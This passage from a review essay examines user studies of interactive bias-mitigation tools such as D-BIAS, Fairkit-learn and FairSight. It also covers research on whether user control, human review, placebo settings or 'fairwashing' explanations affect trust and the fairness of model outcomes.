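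The p values imply a minimum size for the gaps. When ten people rate two tools, a paired t-test (which uses the difference between each person's two ratings) gives a p value below 0.05 only if the average difference is at least 0.72 times the standard deviation of those differences. If that standard deviation was one point, D-BIAS's average trust rating was at least 0.72 points higher than the other tool's on the five-point scale.

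That would be a sizeable advantage, but small studies tend to overestimate effects. If the true advantage were only half a standard deviation, a study of ten people would find a significant result about three times in ten, and each of those results would overstate the advantage by more than 40%. The direction of the D-BIAS results is therefore more believable than their size.

Chance is unlikely to explain all five differences. A bigger worry is that none of the ten participants was a loan officer, a recruiter or anyone else who might have to use such a tool at work. Computer scientists are probably more comfortable than most people with a graph full of arrows, and someone who found it baffling might trust D-BIAS less than a tool with a simple button.

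The participants' comments mostly matched their ratings. One wrote, "D-BIAS better than automated debiasing any day", while a few thought the one-click tool might suit someone who wanted a quick fix. Two worried that a biased user could misuse D-BIAS. Most wanted pop-up explanations of parts of the screen, especially the fairness metrics, so they may not have been sure what the metrics meant. Two also wanted to see exactly what had changed in the data file.

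### What the comparison isolates

Ghai and Mueller built the one-click tool themselves, giving it much the same interface as D-BIAS but no causal graph. They had considered using AIF360's web demonstration, but it looks so different from D-BIAS that people's ratings might have reflected the design. The algorithm behind the tool's button was imaginary, and the tool always displayed the fairness, accuracy and distortion figures that D-BIAS reaches when a user deletes every unfair arrow.

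This is a sensible way to separate the process from the result. The look-alike's fairness scores were as good as D-BIAS's could get, so participants must have trusted D-BIAS more because of something about using it rather than because it showed them better scores.

Because of this design, the study can't show whether people trust D-BIAS more than a real automated toolkit. AIF360's demonstration offers several algorithms, whereas the look-alike offered a single button. A real algorithm would also have produced its own results, which might have been better or worse. Reweighing, for example, doesn't change any records, so its data distortion would be 0%, whereas the look-alike was designed to match D-BIAS's 12%. Some users might well have preferred a tool that didn't alter anyone's record.

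Two of the three results in favour of D-BIAS were also close to guaranteed. The "credit/blame" question favoured the tool that took more input from the user, and one interpretability question was whether users understood how the tool had corrected the data. The look-alike had no method for users to understand and gave no explanation, so a low rating was the only sensible answer. The trust result is more informative, because people can trust a tool they don't understand.

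The comparison with D-BIAS would have been fairer if the automated tool had included a short explanation. A reweighing tool, for example, could show users a table of its four weights and a sentence such as "each hired woman now counts twice as much as each hired man". Nobody knows how much of D-BIAS's lead in trust would have remained over a tool that did this.

The five set tasks may have raised D-BIAS's ratings for trust, interpretability and workload, since they guided people through its best features and gave them more time to get used to it. All ten participants completed every task, which Ghai and Mueller take as a sign that the tool is easy to use. That is a generous reading, because a moderator was there to help and the same people found the look-alike easier.

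Some participants may have rated the researchers' tool generously to please them. They were thinking aloud in front of a moderator, and they could probably guess which tool the researchers had built, since one had an elaborate interactive graph and the other had two buttons. Each participant also used both tools, and the simpler one may look worse to someone who has just used D-BIAS than to someone who has never seen it. Randomizing the order doesn't remove this effect. A researcher could check for it by comparing only the ratings of the tool each person used first, but that would leave about five people per tool.

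### Control or explanation?

Even if the difference in trust is real, its cause is unclear, because D-BIAS gives people both control and explanation. They can edit the arrows in the graph, but they can also look at the graph and list every path from gender to income. Ghai describes how clicking on an arrow brings up a chart of the two columns it connects. Someone who looked at all this without changing anything might trust the tool just as much.

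If users trust a tool mainly because it explains what it does, the developers of AIF360 could gain trust by adding a good display to an automated method, without requiring users to correct the arrows in a causal graph. A display won't be enough if users' trust comes mainly from having control.

An experiment with four versions of the tool could separate the two. The trust scores in this table are invented:

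| | User can't edit | User can edit |
|---|---|---|
| No causal graph | One-click tool: 3.0 | Plain list of variables with sliders: 3.2 |
| Causal graph | One-click tool that shows which arrows it cut: 3.8 | D-BIAS: 4.1 |

Ghai and Mueller's D-BIAS study compared only the version with neither the graph nor editing (top left) and the version with both (bottom right), which differ by 1.1 points in this example. The graph adds 0.8 points for people who can't edit and 0.9 for people who can, while editing adds only 0.2 or 0.3, so explanation accounts for most of the gap. If the 3.2 and the 3.8 were swapped, control would account for most of it, but the study's result would be the same because it tested neither of those versions.

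A few precautions would make such an experiment more convincing. Each person should use only one version, so that nobody can guess which one the researchers favour. Researchers could replay one participant's edits on another's screen, so that people who can't edit end up with the same data as people who can. They would need about 128 people, or 32 for each version, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation.

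Some participants should also get a graph with a serious mistake, such as a reversed arrow. If they trust the tool as much as everyone else, the graph or the editing has raised their trust without making it better calibrated.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested the effect of adding an explanation, though in individual parole decisions and not bias mitigation. Average ratings on the 100-point System Usability Scale were 75.8 when people decided cases alone, 72.8 when they had an AI's recommendation, and 65.2 when they also had a visual explanation of the AI's bias. Adding the explanation thus lowered the average rating by 7.6 points. D-BIAS's poor usability results may likewise come partly from having to read the graph, in which case removing the editing functions wouldn't help much.

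The parole experiment also tested how well people understood the AI's bias. On average, they were right 65% of the time about how biased the AI was and 60% of the time about which group, if any, it treated unfairly. The researchers call this a high degree of understanding, which seems to overstate the result, since two in five answers about the affected group were wrong.

The D-BIAS study had no comparable test. Its interpretability ratings are people's opinions of their own understanding, which can be misleading. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) tested 35 human resources employees and 35 jobseekers who used a fairness dashboard called FairAware. It found that people without technical training don't always understand the metrics they are interpreting, and it recommends short comprehension checks instead of asking users how confident they are. In D-BIAS, a check might ask the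 user to predict how deleting a particular arrow would affect the income gap.

### Do people find more bias?

The comparison of Silva with AIF360 used the real AIF360. Students scored higher at telling real biases from false ones when they used Silva's causal graph. Gu and colleagues later compared the attributes that students had considered biased before and after using each tool. Fourteen students changed their answers after using AIF360 and 15 after using Silva. Those who changed their answers with Silva got an average of 0.53 right, compared with 0.07 for AIF360 (p = 0.026).

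That p value is probably too low. The published test statistic fits two groups of 30, the number of students in the whole study, rather than groups of 14 and 15. With the smaller groups, the same averages and standard deviations would give a p value of about 0.12. The result still favours Silva, but the evidence is weaker than reported.

Gu and colleagues asked people to think aloud while using AIF360, Silva and Google's What-If Tool, an interface for probing a model's performance and fairness. They distinguish tools that make recommendations, such as AIF360, from tools that let people explore, such as Silva. Exploring led people to form and test hypotheses and produced better assessments of bias, but it was hard to get started and people often found it unsatisfying. People liked the quick answers from tools that make recommendations, but with these tools they saw less of the relevant information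 and risked misreading what they did see.

This is nearly the opposite of the D-BIAS result, where people preferred the interactive tool. The contrast may be partly because satisfaction and trust are different things. Another possible reason is that Silva users put in a lot of work and get only a diagnosis, whereas D-BIAS users can download a corrected dataset. The D-BIAS participants also had set tasks to guide them through the difficult early stage. The results give little support to the idea that people naturally prefer the tool that requires more of them.

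Ahn and Lin (2019) compared two interactive tools, their own FairSight and the What-If Tool. FairSight ranks people, for example by how likely they are to repay a loan, and shows where bias enters at each stage. Users can respond by removing variables, switching to a fairness-aware algorithm or adjusting the final ranking. Twenty people, most of them graduate students who knew some machine learning, used both tools on German credit records to pick out the applicants most likely to repay while protecting women from discrimination.

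Ahn and Lin wrote 15 questions, but the What-If Tool could support only nine of them. On those nine, people answered 95% correctly with FairSight and 80% with the What-If Tool, based on 180 answers per tool. They also rated FairSight as significantly more understandable and useful.

These figures show that people could find information in FairSight. An answer counted as correct if the person pointed to the relevant item on the screen, such as a fairness score of 0.85. Participants did not have to judge whether 0.85 was good enough or decide what to do about it. The questions also followed the stages of a framework that Ahn and Lin devised and built FairSight around, which gave FairSight an advantage. Both tools are interactive, so the result does not show how interactive tools compare with automated ones.

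In the FairSight study, participants spent 80% of their exploring time detecting and removing bias in the variables, before they got to any algorithm. Ahn and Lin conclude that a package of fair algorithms and outcome measures won't be enough for practitioners. Participants may also have spent so long on the variables because FairSight made that work easy or interesting, or because its tutorial encouraged it.

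How a tool presents its automatic findings can also affect how much bias people look for. In *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias*, Law, Malik and colleagues (2020) had 16 people audit models that graded employees as below, meeting or above requirements. Software calculated ten measures for each group, such as the model's accuracy for Hispanic men, and flagged any that differed significantly from the figure for everyone outside the group. One prototype listed only the flagged measures, and users could click to see the others. The other displayed every measure and highlighted the flagged ones.

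Participants often wanted to investigate measures that the software hadn't flagged, but they paid less attention to those measures when they used the list, even though they could still open them. That could easily matter for small groups. Suppose a model is right about 6 of 10 Hispanic women and 80% of everyone else. The list would leave out this 20-point gap because, with only ten women, it isn't statistically significant. Both designs formally keep a person in the loop, but the list makes that person less likely to catch what the software missed.

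Law and colleagues suggest using a list when an audit has many measures to review and completeness isn't a priority, and highlighting when there are few measures and missing one would have serious consequences. Audits with many measures and no room for omissions are harder, and they leave these to future research.

### Do people choose fairer models?

The largest of these comparisons, by Johnson and colleagues, looked at the models people ended up with. For homework, 54 students on an advanced software engineering course (30 undergraduates and 24 graduates) each used three tools: Fairkit-learn, AIF360 and scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library with no fairness functions. They used each tool on a different dataset (reoffending, German credit or census incomes), and the order of the tools varied. With each tool, they looked for the most accurate model, the fairest model and the one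 that best balanced accuracy and fairness.

The table shows the average scores of the models they chose for the last two goals. The average odds difference averages the gaps between groups in false positive and true positive rates. Lower is better for both this measure and the parity gap, and the disparate impact ratio should be close to 1.

| Goal | Tool | Average odds difference | Parity gap | Disparate impact ratio | Accuracy |
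|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairest | scikit-learn | 0.163 | 0.213 | 0.570 | 73.4% |
| Fairest | AIF360 | 0.079 | 0.200 | 0.814 | 81.6% |
| Fairest | Fairkit-learn | 0.116 | 0.225 | 0.725 | 78.8% |
| Best balance | scikit-learn | 0.190 | 0.242 | 0.533 | 74.7% |
| Best balance | AIF360 | 0.097 | 0.258 | 0.820 | 82.2% |
| Best balance | Fairkit-learn | 0.086 | 0.229 | 0.829 | 81.5% |

When fairness was the only goal, students chose better models with AIF360 than with Fairkit-learn on every measure in the table, including accuracy. When they had to balance fairness with accuracy, Fairkit-learn did slightly better on fairness and AIF360 slightly better on accuracy. These last differences are small, and Johnson and colleagues give no p values for them, so neither tool was clearly better at the balancing task.

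The paper's more impressive headline claim is that Fairkit-learn users can choose models that are up to 67% fairer and 10% more accurate than those chosen with scikit-learn. But scikit-learn has no fairness functions, so a fairness tool should beat it.

The models that students using Fairkit-learn submitted as the fairest were less accurate than the ones they submitted as the best balance of fairness and accuracy, and had a worse average odds difference and disparate impact ratio. Only the parity gap was slightly better. The students would have done better on most measures by submitting their balanced models for both goals. Perhaps some looked for the best score on one metric and ignored the rest. Fairkit-learn's results depend on how well the user chooses. In the 2023 journal version of the paper, Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes failed to select the fairest models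 even when they had the information to do so.

Fairkit-learn searches for models automatically and gives the user a shortlist to choose from, whereas someone using AIF360's library has to write code to try each option. Because a person makes the choice in both cases, the exercise doesn't compare a human-in-the-loop tool with an automated one. The students also didn't rate their trust in the tools, their control over them or their responsibility for the result.

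When the students worked with scikit-learn, they had no fairness tool. Of the 25 who used a metric to judge fairness, 21 used accuracy or a closely related metric. Eight of those 21 took high accuracy as a sign of fairness, and three took low accuracy as a sign of it. Fifteen students described their choice as an educated guess. Johnson and colleagues recruited people who could program and understood the task, but most of them still had no sound way to tell a fair model from an unfair one. Judging fairness seems to require both metrics and human judgement.

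The students' fairer models were often more accurate as well. Adding a fairness requirement can't improve the accuracy of a perfect search, but Johnson and colleagues point out that nobody searches perfectly. A student who has to think about fairness tries more algorithms and settings, and may find a more accurate model as a result. Fairness and accuracy can also go together in some data. If a bank wrongly assumes that women won't repay their loans, correcting that assumption makes its predictions both fairer and more accurate.

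### Comparisons since 2023

Nobody appears to have repeated the D-BIAS comparison with a real automated algorithm, or with people who make lending or hiring decisions for a living. More recent studies have mostly examined a single tool, or varied the explanation but not the amount of user control.

The most relevant study is *Explanatory Debiasing* (Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues, 2025), which involved 35 healthcare experts. It examined representation bias, which arises when a dataset has too few records from some group for a model to learn about it properly. If a dataset has 500 patients with a mild form of a disease and 150 with a moderate form, the moderate group's representation rate is 150 / 500, or 0.3.

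Automated tools often address representation bias by generating artificial records for the smaller group, but they can produce impossible patients, such as someone with a high obesity level and an underweight body mass index of less than 18. Bhattacharya and colleagues designed a system that lets medical experts choose which groups need more records, set limits on the values and remove records that make no sense. The experts' involvement reduced representation bias without making the model less accurate, and their trust in the system increased.

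This is better evidence than the D-BIAS study in some ways. More than three times as many people took part, and they knew the subject of the data. The experts also had knowledge that an algorithm lacked, since a doctor can quickly spot an impossible patient record. But Bhattacharya and colleagues did not set out to show that domain experts do better than AI specialists. A rise in the experts' trust also doesn't show whether a well-explained automatic correction would have raised it as much.

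## Does control make people trust a system more?

People trusted D-BIAS more than a similar-looking one-click tool, but D-BIAS gave them both more control and more explanation, so control alone may not explain the difference. Experiments on forecasting, image recognition and social media come closer to testing control by itself, but their results conflict.

### Adjusting a forecast

The strongest evidence in favour of control comes from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016). The same researchers had found that people often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when its mistakes are smaller than a human's. They then tested whether people would keep using an imperfect algorithm if allowed to change its answers.

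In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, based on nine facts about each student. They could earn a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. They knew that a statistical model could do the task with an average error of 17.5 percentiles. One group had to choose between relying entirely on the model and relying entirely on their own predictions, and only 32% chose the model. In another group, people who chose the model could adjust each of its predictions by up to 10 percentiles, and 76% chose it. In a further group, they could overrule 10 of its 20 predictions, and 73% chose it. Both groups with some control made smaller errors and earned more money than the first group.

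A second experiment, with 816 people online, tested how much freedom people needed.

| Largest change allowed to each prediction | Share who chose the model | Average change they made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

Almost as many people chose to use the tool when they could move its prediction by two percentiles as when they could move it by ten. This helps designers who want people to accept a tool, but it also means a firm could win acceptance while giving users hardly any say in the result.

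People who choose a model are relying on it, but they may not trust it. Dietvorst and colleagues' third experiment came closer to measuring trust. They assigned 818 people to use the model's predictions unchanged, to adjust them by up to 10 percentiles or to adjust them freely. People who could adjust the predictions were clearly more satisfied with the process. They were also slightly more confident that it had worked well, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

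Everyone then learned how large their errors had been and chose a method for a second round. Of the people who had been able to adjust the model, 30% chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. Control may therefore have improved their opinion of the model itself. But the people without control had not made their own predictions in the first round, so they hadn't found out how hard the task was.

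Relying more on the model helped here because it was more accurate than the people. In the second round, those who used only their own judgement were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, and those who used the model unchanged were off by 18.2. People who could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles did about as well as the model (17.9), while people who could adjust it freely did worse (20.3). Giving people control helped mostly because it made them willing to use the model at all.

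People are also more willing to use another person's forecasts when they can adjust them. In a further experiment, the option to make small adjustments raised the share of people who used an algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who used another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%.

### Having a say

Psychologists call the chance to give an opinion on a decision "voice." In a 1990 experiment by Lind and colleagues, people thought a procedure fairest if they could speak before the decision and least fair if they couldn't speak at all. People who spoke only after the decision gave ratings in between, even though their opinion could no longer change it.

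Giving people a say can also reduce their trust or frustrate them. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) cites research on teams in which members trusted a leader more, and were more confident in the decision, if the leader considered their input. Trust fell if the leader asked for input and then ignored it. Something similar can happen with software. In their 2026 paper, Honeycutt and colleagues cite a study in which users who felt their feedback had made no real difference became more frustrated than they would have been with no way to give feedback.

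A mitigation tool's output can fail to reflect a user's changes even if nobody intended this, as may happen in D-BIAS when modelling error outweighs a small edit. A user who noticed this in the downloaded data might well trust the tool less than a tool that had never offered a slider.

### When corrections lower trust

In line with research on teams, Honeycutt and colleagues expected their 2020 experiment to show that trust rises if a system improves after people correct it and falls if it doesn't. They asked 153 people to review 90 photographs in three rounds. Boxes on the photographs showed where a system had supposedly detected human faces, but the researchers had placed them by hand. Some participants only judged whether the boxes were right. Others also had to delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones, and were told that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds.

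Everyone saw 18 errors in total, but the timing varied. For some people the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds, for others it stayed at 80%, and for the rest it fell from 90% to 70%.

People who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate than people who only judged it. The effect on trust was fairly modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. The researchers found no sign that these differences depended on whether the system got better or worse. People who saw it improve were more likely than those who saw no change to agree that it had used their input correctly, but the improvement had no detectable effect on trust.

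Honeycutt and colleagues think that correcting errors makes them more memorable. Redrawing a box takes much longer than confirming that the system got a photograph right, so people who make corrections spend most of their effort on the system's mistakes. They may also resent the extra work.

In the 2020 experiment, the people who made corrections also believed that the system was learning from those corrections, so the effects of correcting and of that belief couldn't be separated. The first experiment in the 2026 paper tested the two separately with 107 participants. Believing that the system was learning made no detectable difference. Compared with people who only judged the boxes, those who corrected them thought that the system had changed more for the worse, although the face detector's accuracy stayed at 80% throughout.

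The abstract of the 2026 paper reports that making corrections lowered trust, but the first experiment's trust scale showed no significant difference. The result for estimates of the system's accuracy narrowly missed significance, and the result for perceived change only just reached it. This doesn't refute the 2020 finding, because an experiment with 107 people would detect an effect on trust as large as the one in 2020 only about two times in three. The new experiment also isn't a fully independent check, because Honeycutt and colleagues reused the 2020 data for two of its four groups.

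The other two experiments in the 2026 paper used text, with 144 online workers in one and 94 computer science students in the other. A program classified textbook passages as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that had influenced it most. One group only reviewed the results. Another corrected the program's classifications and rated how relevant the words were, and a third also chose a better list of words. The program was right 80% of the time in every round.

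The amount of feedback people gave had no detectable effect on their trust or on how accurate they thought the program was. Participants in all groups tended to think, wrongly, that the program was improving. It was equally wrong to think that the face detector was getting worse.

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the results differed because feedback was more subjective in one task than in the other. A face is either in the photograph or not, so a missed one looks like a plain failure. But it is partly a matter of opinion which five words best show that a passage is about history, so changing the list may feel more like teaching the program to think as you do. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways. The text program gave a reason for each classification and the face detector didn't, which alone could have affected trust. Choosing the words also did not raise trust,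 so these experiments show at most that this kind of control does not harm trust.

### Faces or words?

Bias mitigation involves both kinds of feedback, correcting obvious mistakes and making judgements. In the D-BIAS census graph, an arrow implied that marital status affects gender. Reversing it corrects an obvious mistake by the tool, much like redrawing a box around a face. Deciding whether a hiring gap is fair if it comes from men's and women's choice of degree subject takes judgement, more so than choosing words in a history passage.

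If Honeycutt and colleagues are right, people should lose some trust in D-BIAS while repairing the graph in the first stage, but not while deciding which paths are unfair in the second. Nobody has tested this prediction; Ghai and Mueller's participants rated the tool only after completing both stages.

A designer could avoid the problem by having an expert correct the graph before users see it, as happened in FairPlay. Users might then trust the tool more, but they would have less reason to suspect the remaining arrows. Some loss of trust is healthy if the tool makes mistakes. It becomes a problem when people conclude that a system is getting worse when it isn't, as they did with the face detector.

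The forecasters may also have liked control so much partly because they adjusted predictions without knowing which ones were wrong, so they didn't have to see the model's failures. They could also leave any prediction alone, whereas the people correcting the face detector had to deal with every error. Most mitigation tools are closer to the forecasting task, since users decide how much to change and seldom find out whether a particular edit was right.

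### Doctors and artificial patients

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested the effect of involving people in bias mitigation. They recruited 35 healthcare experts online: 12 physicians, 12 nurses and 11 other workers, such as paramedics and medical researchers. The experts worked with a model trained on 4,303 patient records to predict type 2 diabetes. Each had up to 30 minutes to generate artificial patient records for under-represented groups, check them and retrain the model, repeating these steps as often as time allowed.

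The experts slightly reduced representation bias. For 31 of the 35, the representation rate rose by about 4% on average, and a measure of whether each group had enough records rose by about 6%. Physicians improved the representation rate more than nurses and other workers did. They paid attention to every type of variable, while nurses tended to neglect diagnostic measures and the other workers neglected lifestyle variables.

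The model was 93% accurate at the start. Twenty-four experts raised its accuracy by about two percentage points on average, and the other 11 left it unchanged. The experts who improved the model made more corrections to diagnostic measures in the artificial records, which suggests that their medical knowledge helped.

For comparison, Bhattacharya and colleagues ran an automated version that searched for the settings that gave the best representation, with nobody checking the records. Its model was 93.8% accurate. They report that the experts' models were 1.3% more accurate on average, but that figure seems to include only the 24 experts who improved accuracy. Across all 35 experts, the average lead would be roughly half a percentage point. The 11 experts who left accuracy unchanged ended up with less accurate models than the automated version.

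One measure, the overall quality score for the data, got worse, mainly because the variables became more strongly correlated. Bhattacharya and colleagues argue that this made the data more realistic, since patients with diabetes often have both a high body mass index and high blood pressure. That could well be true, but an automated quality check would have shown only that the experts' changes lowered the score.

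The experts rated their trust in the system before and after the task, and the average rose by about 7%, a statistically significant change. Trust rose clearly among the nine people who had treated diabetic patients for more than five years, but it seems to have fallen among the 15 with the least experience. The paper doesn't discuss this fall, but the test statistic for that group has the opposite sign, and a fall of that size would be close to significant. The average may therefore combine different responses from people who were confident enough to correct a medical record and people who found the task discouraging.

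The study can't show whether control caused the increase in trust, because nobody used the automated version and rated it for comparison. The experts had also spent up to half an hour exploring the data and reading explanations of it, and the screen showed them when their model became more accurate. Any of these could have raised trust by itself. Trust after the task was higher among people who had achieved better representation rates (a correlation of 0.4). They may have trusted the system more because they got better results, but the system displayed those rates, so they may just have enjoyed getting a good score.

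The experts also completed the full NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe mental demand, effort and frustration as slightly elevated, though again there was no other tool to compare them with. Participants asked for an overview of bias by patient group and for automated help in spotting bad records. Some had generated more than 50,000 artificial patients, so although they had formal control over the data, they could not have examined most of it in half an hour. The artificial records also tended to be worse when an expert requested more of them than there were real ones to learn from.

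### Hearing that a person was involved

A company can also tell people that a human has checked a system's work, without giving them any control. Paraschou, Karamanidis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ties of Trust* by showing 29 people in Greece ChatGPT's analysis of how polarising politicians' speeches were. All the participants saw the same two charts, but 15 read that humans had validated the second one, while the other 14 read only that ChatGPT had used a different method.

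People who believed humans had validated the second chart rated its accuracy at 3.93 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 among those who hadn't heard about human validation. Paraschou and colleagues conclude that human involvement significantly increases trust. This is too strong, because the confidence intervals for the two averages overlap, and a rough test from those intervals gives a p value of about 0.06. The group that hadn't heard about human validation also rated the second chart 0.64 points higher than the first, so belief in human validation doesn't explain much of the improvement.

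It also matters who the human is. When the researchers told everyone that data journalists had done the validation, the average rose to 3.86 in the group that hadn't already heard of any human involvement, but didn't change in the group that had. In interviews, some participants worried that journalists would be politically biased. Applicants who have had bad experiences with loan officers might have similar worries about a bank that advertises human review of its lending model.

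These small effects fit a finding cited in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* that human oversight did not detectably change how fair a process seemed. People may reasonably doubt that an unnamed reviewer did much. In the Greek study, 27 of the 29 participants chose to open a speech and read it themselves.

### Controls that do nothing

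If people like having control, a company could be tempted to offer them controls that do nothing. *The illusion of control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) tested settings for a social media feed and found that people were more satisfied when they had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, users often held themselves responsible.

That second result is a problem for the "credit/blame" question in the D-BIAS study. Users who blame themselves for the behaviour of a fake slider would report feeling highly responsible, and a researcher who treated their answers as a measure of accountability would conclude that the fake slider had improved it.

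The effect on satisfaction now looks much weaker than it first did. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, ran a larger experiment with 762 people from a random sample of US households. Participants browsed a Twitter feed with no setting, a slider that adjusted how popular the posts were, or an identical slider that only shuffled them. The fake slider increased satisfaction only slightly. A follow-up with 123 Twitter users found the same small effect.

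Hsu and colleagues also tested several explanations. Only people who used the slider were more satisfied, so the effect didn't come from just having the option. Those who used it probably expected it to improve the feed and then saw what they expected. This suggests that an "adjust fairness" panel in a mitigation tool would do little for trust if nobody used it. A panel that people did use might raise their opinion of the tool even if it had no effect, especially since an unfair decision is harder to recognise than a dull feed.

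Both studies measured satisfaction, not trust, and a social media feed has much lower stakes than a loan. A hospital or bank would take a serious legal risk by installing a fake control. The more likely danger is a control that works but makes little difference, like the two-percentile adjustment that satisfied so many forecasters. A simple safeguard is to show users how many decisions their edit changed, such as 3 applicants out of 1,000, so they can judge how much control they have.

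### Explanations that hide unfairness

Explanations can create unwarranted trust too. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) coined the term in the title of their paper, *Fairwashing*, for making a model appear to respect ethical values when it doesn't. They built LaundryML to show how easily this can be done. The program takes an unfair model whose workings are hidden and searches through short lists of if-then rules for one that gives nearly the same decisions but looks much fairer. The model's owner can then present those rules as the explanation.

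An explanation can match most of a model's decisions and still hide its bias. Suppose a lender's model approves 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. A list of rules meant to explain the model matches its decisions for 180 of these 200 people, or 90%. The other 20 are all women whom the model rejected and the rules would approve. Under the rules, 50 women would be approved, so the gap appears to be 10 percentage points instead of 30. A customer who hears that the explanation is "90% accurate" can't tell that every error makes the lender look fairer.

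A later paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), shows that misleading rules designed to explain one set of a model's decisions can also justify unfair decisions it makes afterwards, and that rules built for one model can make a different model look fair. Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that such explanations will be hard to detect in practice. They propose measuring the risk by finding how fair and how unfair an explanation can make the model look while remaining faithful to it. If the range is wide, the model's owner has plenty of room to choose a flattering explanation.

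An interactive tool could mislead people in a similar way without any dishonesty. A firm might use D-BIAS to cut the arrow from gender to degree subject and then show the corrected graph to job applicants. The graph would accurately show the edited training data, but the model could still favour men among real applicants, because their degree subjects would still be linked to gender. The employee who made the edit might be the most reassured, because they saw the arrow disappear.

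An auditor with the lender's records could find the 30-point gap by counting approvals, regardless of the explanation, but a rejected applicant usually has only the explanation.

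## Do people's corrections make outcomes fairer?

People can trust a tool and feel in control of it while making its decisions less fair. To find out whether people's corrections help, researchers have to put the corrections into a model and measure the result. One group has done this in three studies of loan applications, with mixed results.

### Half helped and half did harm

Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, trained a model on loan decisions from a financial services company. In the 1,000 original decisions, the company accepted foreign applicants at 85% of the rate for citizens. The trained model accepted them at 72% of the rate for citizens, a disparate impact ratio of 0.718. Under a common rule from US law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of discrimination.

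The researchers recruited members of the public online, mostly in Europe, and analysed the work of 388 of them. Each person had 20 minutes to look through 300 of the model's decisions and mark them fair or unfair. They could also change how much any of the 26 variables counted towards a particular applicant's result. The prototype didn't retrain the model, so participants didn't see what their changes would do.

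Of the 388 people, 230 suggested changes, to an average of about four applications each. Nakao and colleagues averaged the weights proposed for each of these applications and left the others unchanged. This raised the ratio from 0.718 to 0.814, just above the legal threshold. They also built a separate model from each person's average weights. Of these 230 models, 115 had a higher ratio than the original (0.91 on average) and 115 had a lower one (0.63 on average).

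At least a few of the people who raised the ratio must have pushed it past 1, or parity, and produced a model that favoured foreigners. The results in this half are too spread out (a standard deviation of 0.15 around 0.91) for all of them to lie between 0.718 and 1. Nakao and colleagues also give no accuracy figures for the adjusted models, so any loss of accuracy is unknown.

People may not have been trying to change how nationality affected decisions. Those who raised the ratio and those who lowered it gave nationality similar weights, and they differed most clearly on credit risk and type of loan. If foreigners in the data had worse credit ratings, someone who thought credit ratings counted for too much would have narrowed the nationality gap by accident.

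Nakao and colleagues think participants noticed the discrimination against foreigners, because they were more likely to call a decision unfair if the applicant was foreign (24% of judgements on the average application, compared with 16% for citizens). But about two thirds of the "unfair" marks were on applications the model had accepted, and only 14% were on those of rejected foreigners, the people the model harmed. Many participants said they had judged whether applicants could afford the loan, so they were probably objecting to risky lending at least as often as to discrimination.

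### Showing people the effects

Taka and colleagues ran two similar studies with a larger public dataset and a more complex model. In the first, 58 people gave the same kinds of feedback, again without seeing its effects. The researchers reversed the outcome of each decision that someone had called unfair, added these cases to the training data and retrained the model.

In the second study, the software retrained the model after each correction, and the 66 participants could see how its accuracy and two fairness metrics for gender, age and marital status had changed. They could also undo their last correction. The table shows the results of pooling everyone's feedback. The demographic parity ratio is the disparate impact ratio between the least and most successful groups, so higher is better.

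| | First study, "unfair" marks only | Second study, "unfair" marks only | Second study, marks and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity ratio, gender | 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.85 → 0.83 | 0.85 → 0.78 |
| Parity ratio, marital status | 0.65 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.71 → 0.69 |
| Parity ratio, age | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.68 → 0.63 | 0.68 → 0.53 |
| Accuracy | 66.6% → 65.0% | 69.9% → 69.2% | 69.9% → 68.0% |

The improvements in the first study were small. Gaps in true positive rates also shrank, by about 7% on average, but some other metrics got worse. Results again varied a lot from person to person. About a quarter of participants worsened the parity ratio for gender in their own models. Almost all of them reduced the average odds difference for gender, but most increased it for marital status and age.

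The pooled results were worse once people could see the effects of their corrections. When the researchers used both the marks and the weights, the parity ratio for age fell by 23%, and all three ratios ended lower than they started. Taka and colleagues describe the changes for gender as slight and the ratio as still above 0.8, but that is true only for the marks alone. With the weights included, the gender ratio fell to 0.78.

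The two studies show that displaying the metrics isn't enough, but not that it did harm, since they used different training data and started from different levels of fairness. More than half of the participants in the second study (35 of 66) said they had judged fairness partly by looking through applications and using their intuition.

They also found the work hard, rating mental demand at 17.2, effort at 17.0 and time pressure at 14.3 on what appears to be the NASA-TLX's usual 21-point scale. Seventeen people complained of too much information or too little time, though 11 called the interface easy, simple or clear. Taka and colleagues recommend giving people at least an hour instead of 20 minutes.

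Participants' average trust in the AI was 3.01 on a seven-point scale. The midpoint is 4, so this looks more like mild distrust than neither trust nor distrust, which is how Taka and colleagues interpret it. They add, reasonably, that wariness is appropriate in someone looking for unfair decisions. Nobody rated their trust before the task or used a version without corrections, so the score doesn't show whether correcting the model made people trust it less.

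### Why pooling helps, and when it doesn't

One person's corrections are a poor guide to how a whole model should change. In the study by Nakao and colleagues, a typical person edited only a handful of applications, and the researchers then applied that person's average weights to everyone, so one odd judgement could affect hundreds of decisions. Combining many people's corrections tends to cancel out errors in opposite directions.

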